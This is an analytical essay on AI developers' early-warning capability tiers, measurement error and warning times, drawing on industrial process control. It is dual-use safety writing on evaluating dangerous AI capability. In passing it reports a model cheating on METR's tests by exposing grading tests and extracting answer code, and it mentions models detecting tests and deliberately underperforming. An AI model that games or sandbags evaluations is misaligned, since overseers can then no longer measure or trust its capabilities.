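None of these levels is an early warning, but Meta has a procedure that works more like a control chart. Before training a model, staff identify a "reference class" of comparable models from Meta and other companies, and predict what the new model will be able to do. During development, they compare its performance with those predictions and with the skills the dangerous scenarios require. The results can trigger further tests, so a model that does much better than its reference class would attract attention even if it were far from high risk. Meta does not say how large a difference is significant, and the comparison could miss a danger that was growing steadily across the whole class.

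### Yellow lines and the EU's safety margins

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, published a framework in July 2025 that sets two lines for each risk. The yellow line is an early-warning indicator, and the red line marks an intolerable risk. A model below the yellow line can go into routine use with continued monitoring. A model between the two lines needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. Above the red line, the developer should suspend the model's development, its release or both. Crossing the yellow line therefore both warns that a model is nearing the red line and triggers restrictions.

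The laboratory tested a range of recent models and found that none had crossed a red line, or the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and the laboratory could not rule out that most had also crossed the one for biological and chemical risks. A line that most models have crossed is little help in deciding which model needs attention, but it can still justify restrictions on all of them.

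The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, also from July 2025, lets each company define its own tiers. It is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Meta declined to sign it. Its safety and security chapter requires companies to define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, or to justify another criterion if tiers are unsuitable. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached. Companies must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their existing models have reached. If a model reached Critical, OpenAI's top tier for cyber risk, OpenAI, which signed the code, would need to add a higher tier or judge that risk another way.

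The code requires a company to leave a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for improvements after the assessment, tests that fail to draw out a model's full ability, and safeguards that work less well than expected. It therefore covers both the growth that early-warning tiers allow for and the measurement error that leads companies to make precautionary declarations. In the hacking example, allowing 30 tasks for three months of growth and another 15 for undetected ability would put the tier at 75. The code lets the company choose the size of the margin. If the risk is unacceptable with the margin included, the company cannot simply go ahead and may have to restrict or withdraw the model.

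### Published numbers

Hardly any of these tiers has a test score attached.

| Tier | What it indicates | Published number | What a crossing requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's alert threshold | A critical level may be near | None | Closer assessment and a response plan |
| Google DeepMind's tracked level | Significant but not severe harm | None | Proportionate safeguards and a risk assessment |
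| OpenAI's High | Existing routes to severe harm become easier | Size of severe harm | Safeguards before release |
| Anthropic's CB-1 | Help with known types of weapon | None | Protective measures |
| Meta's high risk | Release could contribute to a catastrophe | Expert time in one scenario | Safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow line | A red line may be near | Scores of the models it tested | Stronger safeguards and controlled release |
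| EU code's risk tiers | Set by each company | None | An acceptable risk with a safety margin |

The numbers that do exist usually describe the danger, not the test result that would reveal it. In one of Meta's scenarios, a model finds and exploits software flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find. OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement includes producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. An outsider can understand these definitions but would still have to decide which test results were good enough evidence.

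Companies have been more willing to publish numbers for when to test. In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements. These figures limit how much a model can change between tests. To place an early-warning tier, a company would also need to know how much ability each increase was likely to add.

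### Independent gradings

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that most of the policies describe dangerous levels of ability, but this count does not measure how precise those thresholds are.

SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded precision more directly in late 2025, scoring twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practice from all twelve would have scored 52%. The most common gaps included having no numerical limit on acceptable risk and no specified level of ability at which the company would pause development.

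These grades predate the 2026 frameworks from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, so they do not cover the tracked levels or Meta's new rules. Companies also lose marks for not stating a numerical risk limit, although Koessler and colleagues think nobody can yet estimate that risk reliably. A low score for that reason does not necessarily mean a company's capability thresholds are vague.

More recently, thezvi has criticised all the leading developers for increasingly running many tests and then judging the results as a whole, while refusing to commit to anything in advance. He considers their decisions reasonable so far, but thinks the approach would fail completely at a company that only wanted to appear safe. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its framework that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis.

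Some judgement is unavoidable because a result depends so much on the testers' effort. But a company can publish the score that triggers a closer look and still use judgement in deciding what to do next, as sterile drug makers do with their alert levels. Google DeepMind already publishes its models' RE-Bench scores. If it also published the score at which it would raise an alert, outsiders could check that part of its verdict without having to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

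## Why control limits do not fit a rising capability measure

A control chart suits a process that stays near one level when nothing is wrong. The flour plant's bags average 500 grams this month and should average the same next month. AI developers try to make each new model better than the last, so the models' scores rise when development goes as planned. The first premise of the argument from precedent, that the normal range and the reading error are known, is therefore much harder to meet.

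AI capability has risen steadily on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number for general ability. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. In an earlier analysis, Epoch estimated a rise of about 15 points a year since April 2024, compared with about 8 before that.

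### Fixed and recalculated limits

Between March 2023 and June 2026, 18 models set a new record on the index, starting with GPT-4. The first five scored an average of 127.8 with a standard deviation of 1.6, so a control chart that used them as its baseline would have had an upper control limit of 132.6. All 13 later records exceeded that limit. The alarms would have correctly indicated that the models had changed, but they would not have helped anyone decide which model to investigate, because every new record would have set one off.

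Recalculating the limits from all earlier records each time has the opposite effect. The first two models after the baseline, o1-mini and o1, would still have exceeded their limits, but none of the next 11 would have. When Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, the limit would have been 180. A model could have beaten the previous record by 18 points, or about 16 months of progress, without crossing the limit.

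A rising trend inflates the standard deviation, which keeps the limit above the measure. If a series of at least five points rises in a straight line, the next value on the line is only 1.7 to 1.9 standard deviations above the mean of the earlier ones, however steep the line. Steady growth would therefore never reach even a two-sigma warning limit.

Many factories that plot single readings avoid this inflation by estimating the spread from the differences between successive readings. On the Epoch index, this method gives a limit of about 150 for Claude Fable 5, and all 13 later records would exceed their own limits. Whether the chart signals almost always or almost never depends on the formula, because the series has no normal level for the limits to surround.

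### Regression charts for tool wear

Some factory processes also drift in normal use. The cutting tool on a lathe wears down, so each metal shaft it cuts comes out slightly thicker than the one before. For such a process, engineers can use a regression chart, which replaces the flat centre line with a sloping one fitted to the expected drift. They draw the control limits parallel to this line and judge each shaft by its distance from it.

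Suppose a new tool cuts shafts 20.000 mm thick, wear adds 2 micrometres an hour, and individual shafts vary around the expected thickness with a standard deviation of 3 micrometres. After five hours the expected thickness is 20.010 mm, and the upper control limit, three standard deviations above that, is 20.019 mm. If the tool chips and the next shaft measures 20.025 mm, the chart signals, even though a buyer might accept anything up to 20.050 mm.

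The same method is process control's best answer to rising AI scores. On the Epoch index, the centre line would rise by about 15 points a year. If records vary around it with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the upper two-sigma warning limit is 3 points above the line. A model that reaches this limit is 3/15 of a year, or about 2.4 months, ahead of the trend.

The assumed spread of 1.5 points is reasonable. The 13 records behind Epoch's current line have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points around it, and the furthest, GPT-5 Pro, is just over 2 points below. If the spread is 1.5 points and the departures follow a normal distribution, the upper warning limit would give a false alarm about once every six years at the recent rate of about seven new records a year.

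A regression chart would probably have caught the largest recent change in the trend. Epoch fitted a line, rising by 6 points a year, to models that do not reason step by step before answering. In December 2024 that line stood at about 134, and the top of Epoch's 90% range for the next record was about 139. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 142.7. But Epoch fitted the line in hindsight and included some models released after o1, so a chart in use at the time might have been less clear.

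### Choosing and maintaining the trend line

The user has to keep the line fixed, because refitting it after every new model would gradually absorb an acceleration into the trend, as recalculating the limits does on an ordinary chart. But a fixed line becomes less certain as it extends beyond the data. Epoch's 90% range for the next record reached 5 points above the line in June 2026 and widens to 6.4 points by the end of December. A model would then have to be more than five months ahead of trend to fall outside it. This range is much wider than the example's 3-point limit because it also allows for errors in the scores and the slope.

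The shape of the line is uncertain too. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted later data. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, performed best on three of four measures, but several curves that bend upwards also performed well. If one of those curves were the centre line, a model that looks early against a straight line might look normal.

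Progress had not accelerated on the fourth measure, which came from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where models are easier to train because developers can check answers automatically. An acceleration on the general index may therefore not extend to the laboratory skills that matter for biological weapons.

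A further problem is that outsiders can plot only the models they know about. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave the testers unusually deep access, estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi recounts this estimate and points out that with public models alone, one could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump. The acceleration became clear only when Anthropic's internal models were included.

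METR also looked for the cause of the acceleration, as factory staff do when a control chart signals a change. Its researchers estimated that growing use of AI in research and development could account for about 80% of it, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). Readers cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

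### Acceleration and closeness to harm

Even a perfect regression chart would detect only acceleration. Suppose models become dangerous at 170 points on the Epoch index. The current trend line reaches 170 at the start of January 2027, so a model on the line at that date would be dangerous but would not set off a warning. In November 2024, when the line stood at 140, a model with 143 points would have set off a warning, although it was 27 points, or nearly two years at the trend's pace, below the danger level.

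Engineers decide when to replace a worn tool by comparing the line itself, not the departures from it, with the specification limit. In the lathe example, the line will reach 20.050 mm after 25 hours, so they might replace the tool after 20 hours to leave room for variation between shafts. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds rely on the same reasoning.

An AI developer can't yet do this calculation with the Epoch index, because nobody has established which score is dangerous. The index measures general ability, while a capability threshold concerns a particular kind of harm, so two models that both score 160 could differ a good deal in how well they help a novice grow a virus.

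A regression chart can still be useful alongside a tier placed by time. The developer sets that tier from a forecast, and a signal on the chart means that scores are now rising faster than forecast. If the pace doubled from 15 to 30 points a year, the gap between the scores and the old line would pass 3 points after 2.4 months, though the developer might not notice until the next record appeared. The developer could then test sooner and lower the tier.

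### Checking the measuring instrument

The examples so far have assumed that the scores are accurate. A factory has to check the accuracy of its measurements before it sets control limits, using a procedure called measurement system analysis. In a typical study, three operators each weigh the same ten bags of flour two or three times. Differences between one operator's readings of the same bag show how repeatable the measurement is, and differences between operators show whether other people can reproduce it. Engineers also weigh reference objects of known mass to find any bias, and check whether the bias changes with the weight or over time.

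An imprecise instrument makes the process look more variable than it is. If the bags vary with a standard deviation of 4 grams and the balance adds an independent error of 3 grams, the readings will have a standard deviation of 5 grams, the square root of 16 + 9. The control limits will then be 25% too wide. The car industry commonly accepts an instrument whose error is below 10% of the total variation and rejects one above 30%, so it would reject this balance, whose error is 60%.

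The best-known instrument for AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with software tools, is METR's time horizon. This is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the usual procedure:

1. Experienced professionals attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security. The average time of the successful attempts becomes the length of the task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.
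2. The model attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The readings are imprecise even when nothing unusual happens. METR (2026) puts the historical error at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. METR's David Rein described the measurement as "extremely noisy" when writing about a later result (quoted in Understanding AI).

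The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than those that take 2 minutes, whereas difficulty rises steadily on either side of that range. A model can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a developer put a warning tier at 3 minutes and an upper tier at 30, a model that reached the first would need only a small gain in capability to reach the second.

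Past readings can also change. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a statistical mistake had lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%, and older models' by less. It also found that the results were becoming more sensitive to the choice of analysis as models solved more of the tasks.

The trend is more reliable than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons allowing for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the growth rate changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every reading by the same amount leaves the growth rate unchanged, so it does little harm to a regression chart, but it matters to a developer who compares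 the latest reading with a fixed threshold. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, that could distort the growth rate too, because their times would understate how long those tasks would take the people who did the easier ones.

### METR's readings for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software setup. In one case, it revealed the tests METR would use to grade it by hiding code in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

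| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, the standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, because the model has not shown that it can do the task. But the model might have been able to do the task honestly, and discarding the attempt avoids assuming either way. In this case, discarding attempts also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do, though finding a hidden answer also takes skill that could be relevant to a cyber threshold.

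METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, and the highest is about 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds barefoot and over 3,000 in boots. If time horizons double every four months, a 24-fold difference corresponds to about a year and a half of progress, so the figures could not have placed the model within a warning tier.

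Two of the three estimates were also above 16 hours, and METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above that length are unreliable with its existing tasks. To locate the 50% point, METR needs some tasks that a model usually fails, and the best models had begun to solve even the hardest ones.

METR relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol was dangerous. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the existing state of the art and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. The conclusion may well be right, but the trend is weak evidence for it, because a developer that fills in a missing measurement with the trend's prediction will not notice a model that has departed from the trend.

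METR extended the range in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new version includes tasks that would take people far longer and more open-ended ones. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The full title of the update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

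### Saturated and faulty benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. Further progress then has hardly any effect on the score. The formula that Epoch AI uses for one of its mathematics indices shows why:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose a test has 43 questions of equal difficulty and a is 1. A model whose ability matches the difficulty gets 50% right, and a gain of one unit in ability raises this to 73%, or about ten more questions. For a model already four units above the difficulty, the same gain raises the score from 98.2% to 99.3%, or about half a question. On a control chart of these scores, progress would appear to have stopped.

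When FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Epoch had addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems in June 2026.

In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether models can fix real software faults. At least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, so a model that wrote correct code every time could still fail about one task in six. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training, which would raise their scores.

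Developers can replace a saturated or faulty test, and the Frontier Model Forum describes this as normal practice. But each replacement interrupts the record that a control chart depends on. Shewhart wanted at least 25 samples of four measurements each before calling a process stable, and few AI benchmarks remain useful for that many record-setting models.

### Under-elicitation

Even a sound benchmark can give a low reading if the testers have not drawn out everything the model can do, which is called under-elicitation. For example, GPT-4 Turbo rose from 5% to 71% on the same software flaws. In a factory study, two operators getting such different readings from the same item would be a failure of reproducibility.

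Averaging several readings reduces random error, but it does not correct for under-elicitation. If a developer runs the same test 100 times with the same weak tools, all 100 scores will be too low. Barnett and Thiergart write that there is no principled way to tell whether testers have reached a model's full ability. A model may also learn a missing skill from information in its instructions, so failing every part of a dangerous task in a test does not prove that it would fail in use. Refusals can also make scores too low. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to distinguish a model that can't answer from one that has learned to refuse.

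Models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it, which is impossible for a bag of flour.

Other errors make models look more capable than they are. METR uses well-defined tasks that a computer can grade, and found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly overstate what models can do in real research. He cites data from inside OpenAI, where the length of task that models completed with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

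A developer therefore can't correct every score by the same amount in the same direction. Naam's evidence is mainly relevant to how soon AI will automate research, where progress depends on a lot of messy work. For a cyber threshold, under-elicitation is the greater concern, because an attacker who finds better tools may need to succeed only once.

### Measurement error in clean rooms and radiation protection

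Measurements in the older fields are not always accurate either. A laboratory can calibrate a radiation badge by exposing it to a known dose, but the badge may misstate a worker's dose if the worker turns away from the source or stands partly behind a shield. International recommendations allow an estimate near the dose limit to be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, so an estimate of 20 mSv could reflect a true dose of about 13 to 30 mSv. The error can be larger when estimating an intake of radioactive material whose timing is unknown.

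Colony counts are less accurate still, normally varying by about a factor of three in either direction. The uncertainty METR gives for its earlier time horizons, a factor of two, is no worse than that.

But the first premise allows a large measurement error, provided its size is known. A plant can test how many microbes a swab misses and allow for the loss. AI testers have no model of known ability to use as a reference, and their error has grown as models have improved. Clean rooms present a similar difficulty at very low counts, but their operators can calculate a recovery rate from hundreds of samples. AI developers have too few new models to do the same.

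Knowing the size of a measurement error also lets people set a tier safely below a limit. If a badge may read too low by a factor of 1.5, a worker whose reading is just under an investigation level of 5 mSv has received at most about 7.5 mSv, well below the limit of 20 mSv. To allow for the 24-fold disagreement over GPT-5.6 Sol in the same way, a developer would have to set its warning tier at one twenty-fourth of the dangerous time horizon. With time horizons doubling every four months, models would pass that tier about 18 months before they became dangerous.

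## How capability growth shortens the time between tiers

A worker exposed at a rate of 20 mSv a year reaches an investigation level of 6 mSv after 0.3 of a year. The employer then has 0.7 of a year, or about 256 days, before the dose reaches 20 mSv. If the investigation takes a month, the worker receives another 1.7 mSv. After that, the employer can cut the dose rate at once with a new shield or a change of duties.

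When a quantity builds up steadily like this, a tier at 30% of the limit leaves 70% of the total time to the limit. This makes it easy to meet the second premise of the argument from precedent, that the operator has enough time to respond between the tiers. AI capability has grown differently on some measures. METR's time horizon, for example, has grown roughly exponentially, multiplying by about the same factor in each period, so most of the time to a threshold has already passed when it reaches 30% of that threshold.

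### The warning-time formula

Suppose a quantity doubles every D days, and a developer puts the lower tier at a fraction f of the capability threshold. To get from one tier to the other, the quantity has to grow by a factor of 1/f. In t days it grows by a factor of 2^(t/D), so the warning time is the value of t that satisfies:

2^(t/D) = 1/f

Taking logarithms to base 2 gives:

warning time = D × log2(1/f)

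The logarithm is the number of doublings between the tiers. It equals 1 for a tier at half the threshold, 2 for a tier at a quarter and 1.74 for a tier at 30%.

For example, a developer might consider a time horizon of 40 hours dangerous and set its lower tier at 12 hours. Growing from 12 to 40 hours takes 1.74 doublings, so if the time horizon doubles every 120 days, the developer gets 208 days of warning. Starting from one minute, the time horizon would take 9.5 doublings to reach the 12-hour tier and 11.2 to reach 40 hours. The warning would therefore arrive after about 85% of the time had passed, compared with 30% for the radiation worker.

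The warning time depends only on the ratio between the tiers, so a lower tier set at 30% of the threshold gives the same warning whether the threshold is 40 hours or 400. To gain one more doubling time of warning, the developer has to halve the lower tier.

### Doubling times since 2019, 2023 and 2024

Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in a METR paper and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, a tier at 30% gives about a year's warning. In January, METR (2026) published new estimates based on a larger set of tasks. These estimates give the following warning times.

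| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Warning from a tier at 30% | Warning from a tier at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 340 days | 651 days |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 228 days | 435 days |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 155 days | 296 days |

The longest series mixes two sets of tasks, because METR reused old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them. The fit since 2024 is the best guide to the near future if the faster pace continues, but it is based on the fewest models. Even for the fit since 2023, METR's 95% confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days, so a 30% tier would give between 186 and 280 days of warning.

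The expected warning time also depends on the choice of tasks. With METR's older tasks and mostly the same models, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, so a developer would have expected 287 days of warning instead of 228. METR made these estimates before its March correction, which would lengthen the doubling times a little.

The UK's AI Security Institute published a later estimate in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). Using METR's data for 80% reliability, it calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, or 4 months with Claude Mythos Preview included. At either rate, a 30% tier gives about seven months' warning.

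The institute also revised its estimate of the doubling time for its own hacking tasks, from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. A developer that set a 30% tier in November would have expected 14 months of warning, but by February it would have had to expect only eight. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. The institute does not know whether the models mark a faster trend or an isolated break, partly because they solved nearly all of its longest tasks.

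All these figures assume that each doubling takes the same amount of time. Fithian found that the time-horizon scale is uneven, so this assumption may not hold between a given pair of tiers.

### Time left after testing

A developer can't use the whole warning time to respond, because it first has to detect that a model has passed the lower tier. If it tests every three months, up to 91 days may pass before the next tests start. It then has to run the tests and check the results. METR makes about 1,000 test runs to measure one model's time horizon. These could in theory finish in a day, but software breaks, tasks need repairs and reviewers have to check for cheating, so the whole evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks.

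If testing and analysis together take 105 days, a doubling time of 196 days leaves 235 days to build safeguards after the 30% tier is reached. A doubling time of 89 days leaves only 50. The doubling time has fallen by 55%, but the time for building safeguards has fallen by 79%, because testing and analysis still take 105 days.

Readings that are too low further reduce the time available. METR averages only the successful human attempts at each task, and ErnestScribbler calculated that allowing for failed attempts would raise models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. If the true values are that much higher and time horizons double every 89 days, models would reach a dangerous time horizon about 30 to 50 days earlier than the readings suggest. A 47% correction would leave almost none of the remaining 50 days.

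A developer could gain time by pausing training, much as an employer can stop a worker's exposure by moving them to another job. But a pause is far more expensive, so the developer has more reason to put it off.

### Models that pass both tiers at once

The formula treats growth as smooth, although developers usually measure it one model at a time. Only a model with more than 3.3 times its predecessor's time horizon can skip a tier at 30%. In METR's January estimates, the record rose during 2025 from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 121 for o3, 214 for GPT-5 and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5, so each new model had between 1.5 and 2 times the time horizon of the one before. None of these increases was large enough to skip a tier at 30%, but any of them could have skipped one at 70%.

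In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought there were reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. He judged that progress had instead been somewhat faster than before, without any very large jumps, even though companies had greatly scaled up their training. At the time, METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes.

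Hacking tests in 2026 give a better example of a skipped tier. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, averaged 22 steps and finished in 3 of 10 attempts.

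If a developer had set its lower tier at an average of 20 steps and its upper tier at the first complete attack, Opus 4.6 would have been below both and Mythos Preview above both. No tested model would have scored in between, so the lower tier would have given no warning.

The size of the jump depends partly on what the developer counts. The average number of steps rose by 38%, while complete attacks went from none to 30% of attempts. The two measures differ because a long attack fails if any necessary step fails. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a 90% chance of success at each step would give a 3% chance of finishing, 95% would give 19%, and 98% would give 52%. The rate of complete attacks can therefore stay at zero for a long time and then rise abruptly, so a tier based on it gives less notice than one based on average progress.

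A model can also improve between releases. The institute later tested a version of Mythos Preview from further along in its development, and it finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished "Cooling Tower", a second simulation that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Models also did better when the institute let them process more tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) during an attempt, up to 100 million, the highest limit it tried. Users with a larger budget might therefore bring a model to a tier it did not reach in testing.

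These simulations are easier to attack than most real companies because they have no active defenders and do not penalize a model for setting off security alerts. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Finishing the simulation therefore does not establish that a model has reached a developer's capability threshold, although it shows how quickly a test result can change.

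### OpenAI's cyber levels in 2026

Almost seven months passed between OpenAI's first launch under its High level for cybersecurity and its classification of a model as Critical. The company released the High model, GPT-5.3-Codex, on 5 February 2026. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level, and on 1 September it classified Astra as Critical.

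That is the warning time a 30% tier would provide if capability doubled every four months. The match may be a coincidence, since OpenAI does not define High as a fraction of Critical. OpenAI also released models in between, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it did not go from one level to the other in a single step.

The useful warning was probably shorter than seven months. As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, so a model may not have definitely reached High until later. OpenAI's framework also requires safeguards against Critical abilities while a model is still in development, so the company needed them before it finished classifying Astra. It arguably needed them by 7 August, six months after the first High launch, when it could no longer rule out Critical.

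### More frequent testing

Developers can notice a crossing sooner by testing more often. In the earlier example with an 89-day doubling time, monthly tests would leave 111 days for the response instead of 50, and weekly tests would leave 134. But no testing schedule can leave more than 155 days, because models take only that long to grow from one tier to the other.

Testing during training can also divide a jump in capability into smaller increases. If a developer had tested Mythos Preview several times during its development, one of the unfinished versions might have averaged 19 or 20 steps on the network attack. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers already watch what it calls leading indicators during training, such as benchmark scores or how well the model predicts text. When an indicator departs far from its usual pattern, they test the model more thoroughly. If these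 tests confirm the concern, they may tighten security for the rest of the training run.

Some developers are also trying tests that give partial credit or break a hard task into component skills. For example, counting the steps completed in the network attack would have shown improvement while the number of full attacks was still zero.

Google DeepMind carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model. After further training, it checks whether the later version is much more capable, and it repeats the full assessment if the gain could undermine its earlier judgement about the risk. The company may also test more often or move its alert thresholds if progress becomes too fast for the existing safety buffer. Moving a threshold far enough could be difficult, because if the doubling time halved, a developer would have to lower a 30% tier to 9% to keep the same warning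 time, and its current model might already be above 9%.

Several things limit what frequent testing can achieve:

- Tests on an unfinished model can be misleading. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a benchmark may not be informative until the developer has fine-tuned the model, so some abilities may appear only near the end.
- The quickest tests reveal the least about harm. Nobody can yet reliably predict what a given gain on an automated benchmark means for real-world abilities, and simulations with novices are far too slow to repeat every week.
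- More tests produce more false alarms, as they do on control charts. They can also produce false reassurance, since an unexpectedly low score may come from a faulty test or from a model that is deliberately underperforming.
- Testers have limited capacity. In the summer of 2026, METR still had no time horizon for several recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and it warns that its chart is not a complete record of the most capable ones.

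A developer can get around some of these limits by running quick tests often and slower ones only when a quick test's score rises unexpectedly. This saves effort, but the slower tests must still finish before the model reaches the upper tier.

### Evidence that progress has stayed close to trend

The examples of rapid change come mostly from individual models and from one field, cybersecurity. Overall progress has been steadier. The Epoch index has risen by about the same amount each year since 2024, at least for public models. A steady trend lets a developer choose a tier based on the past doubling time with more confidence.

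Results on real work are also less dramatic than those on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often coding agents completed the company's research tasks without help in March and October 2026. The success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The October rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for one kind of programming.

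These gains are gradual but fairly quick. Agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could complete at those success rates at least doubled in about seven months. If that pace continued, a 30% tier would give at most a year of warning.

Naam's figures from OpenAI show much slower growth, but at 80% reliability. Both findings can be true, because models may get better at occasionally completing long tasks without becoming dependable at them. Dependability matters a great deal to a company that wants to automate its research, but much less to a hacker who can try an attack 20 times. A developer that measured only 80% reliability could therefore overestimate its warning time for cyberattacks.

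The time between tiers may also depend on the kind of task. Newsroom America reports that METR's November update found continued exponential progress on some abilities, but that models were still weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. Judgement is harder to train because success is often poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm. Many hacking tasks have a clear result, since the model either gets into the system or doesn't. Warning times may therefore be shorter for hacking than for abilities that depend on judgement, and a developer would need to estimate a separate doubling time for each.

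Even with a constant four-month doubling time, a 30% tier gives only seven months of warning. Evidence from public models gives reason to doubt that warning times are shrinking further, but some evidence from inside Anthropic suggests that they are.

### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

One of Anthropic's thresholds is the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode about METR's investigation. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. In August 2026, it reported that it did not believe its models had reached this point.

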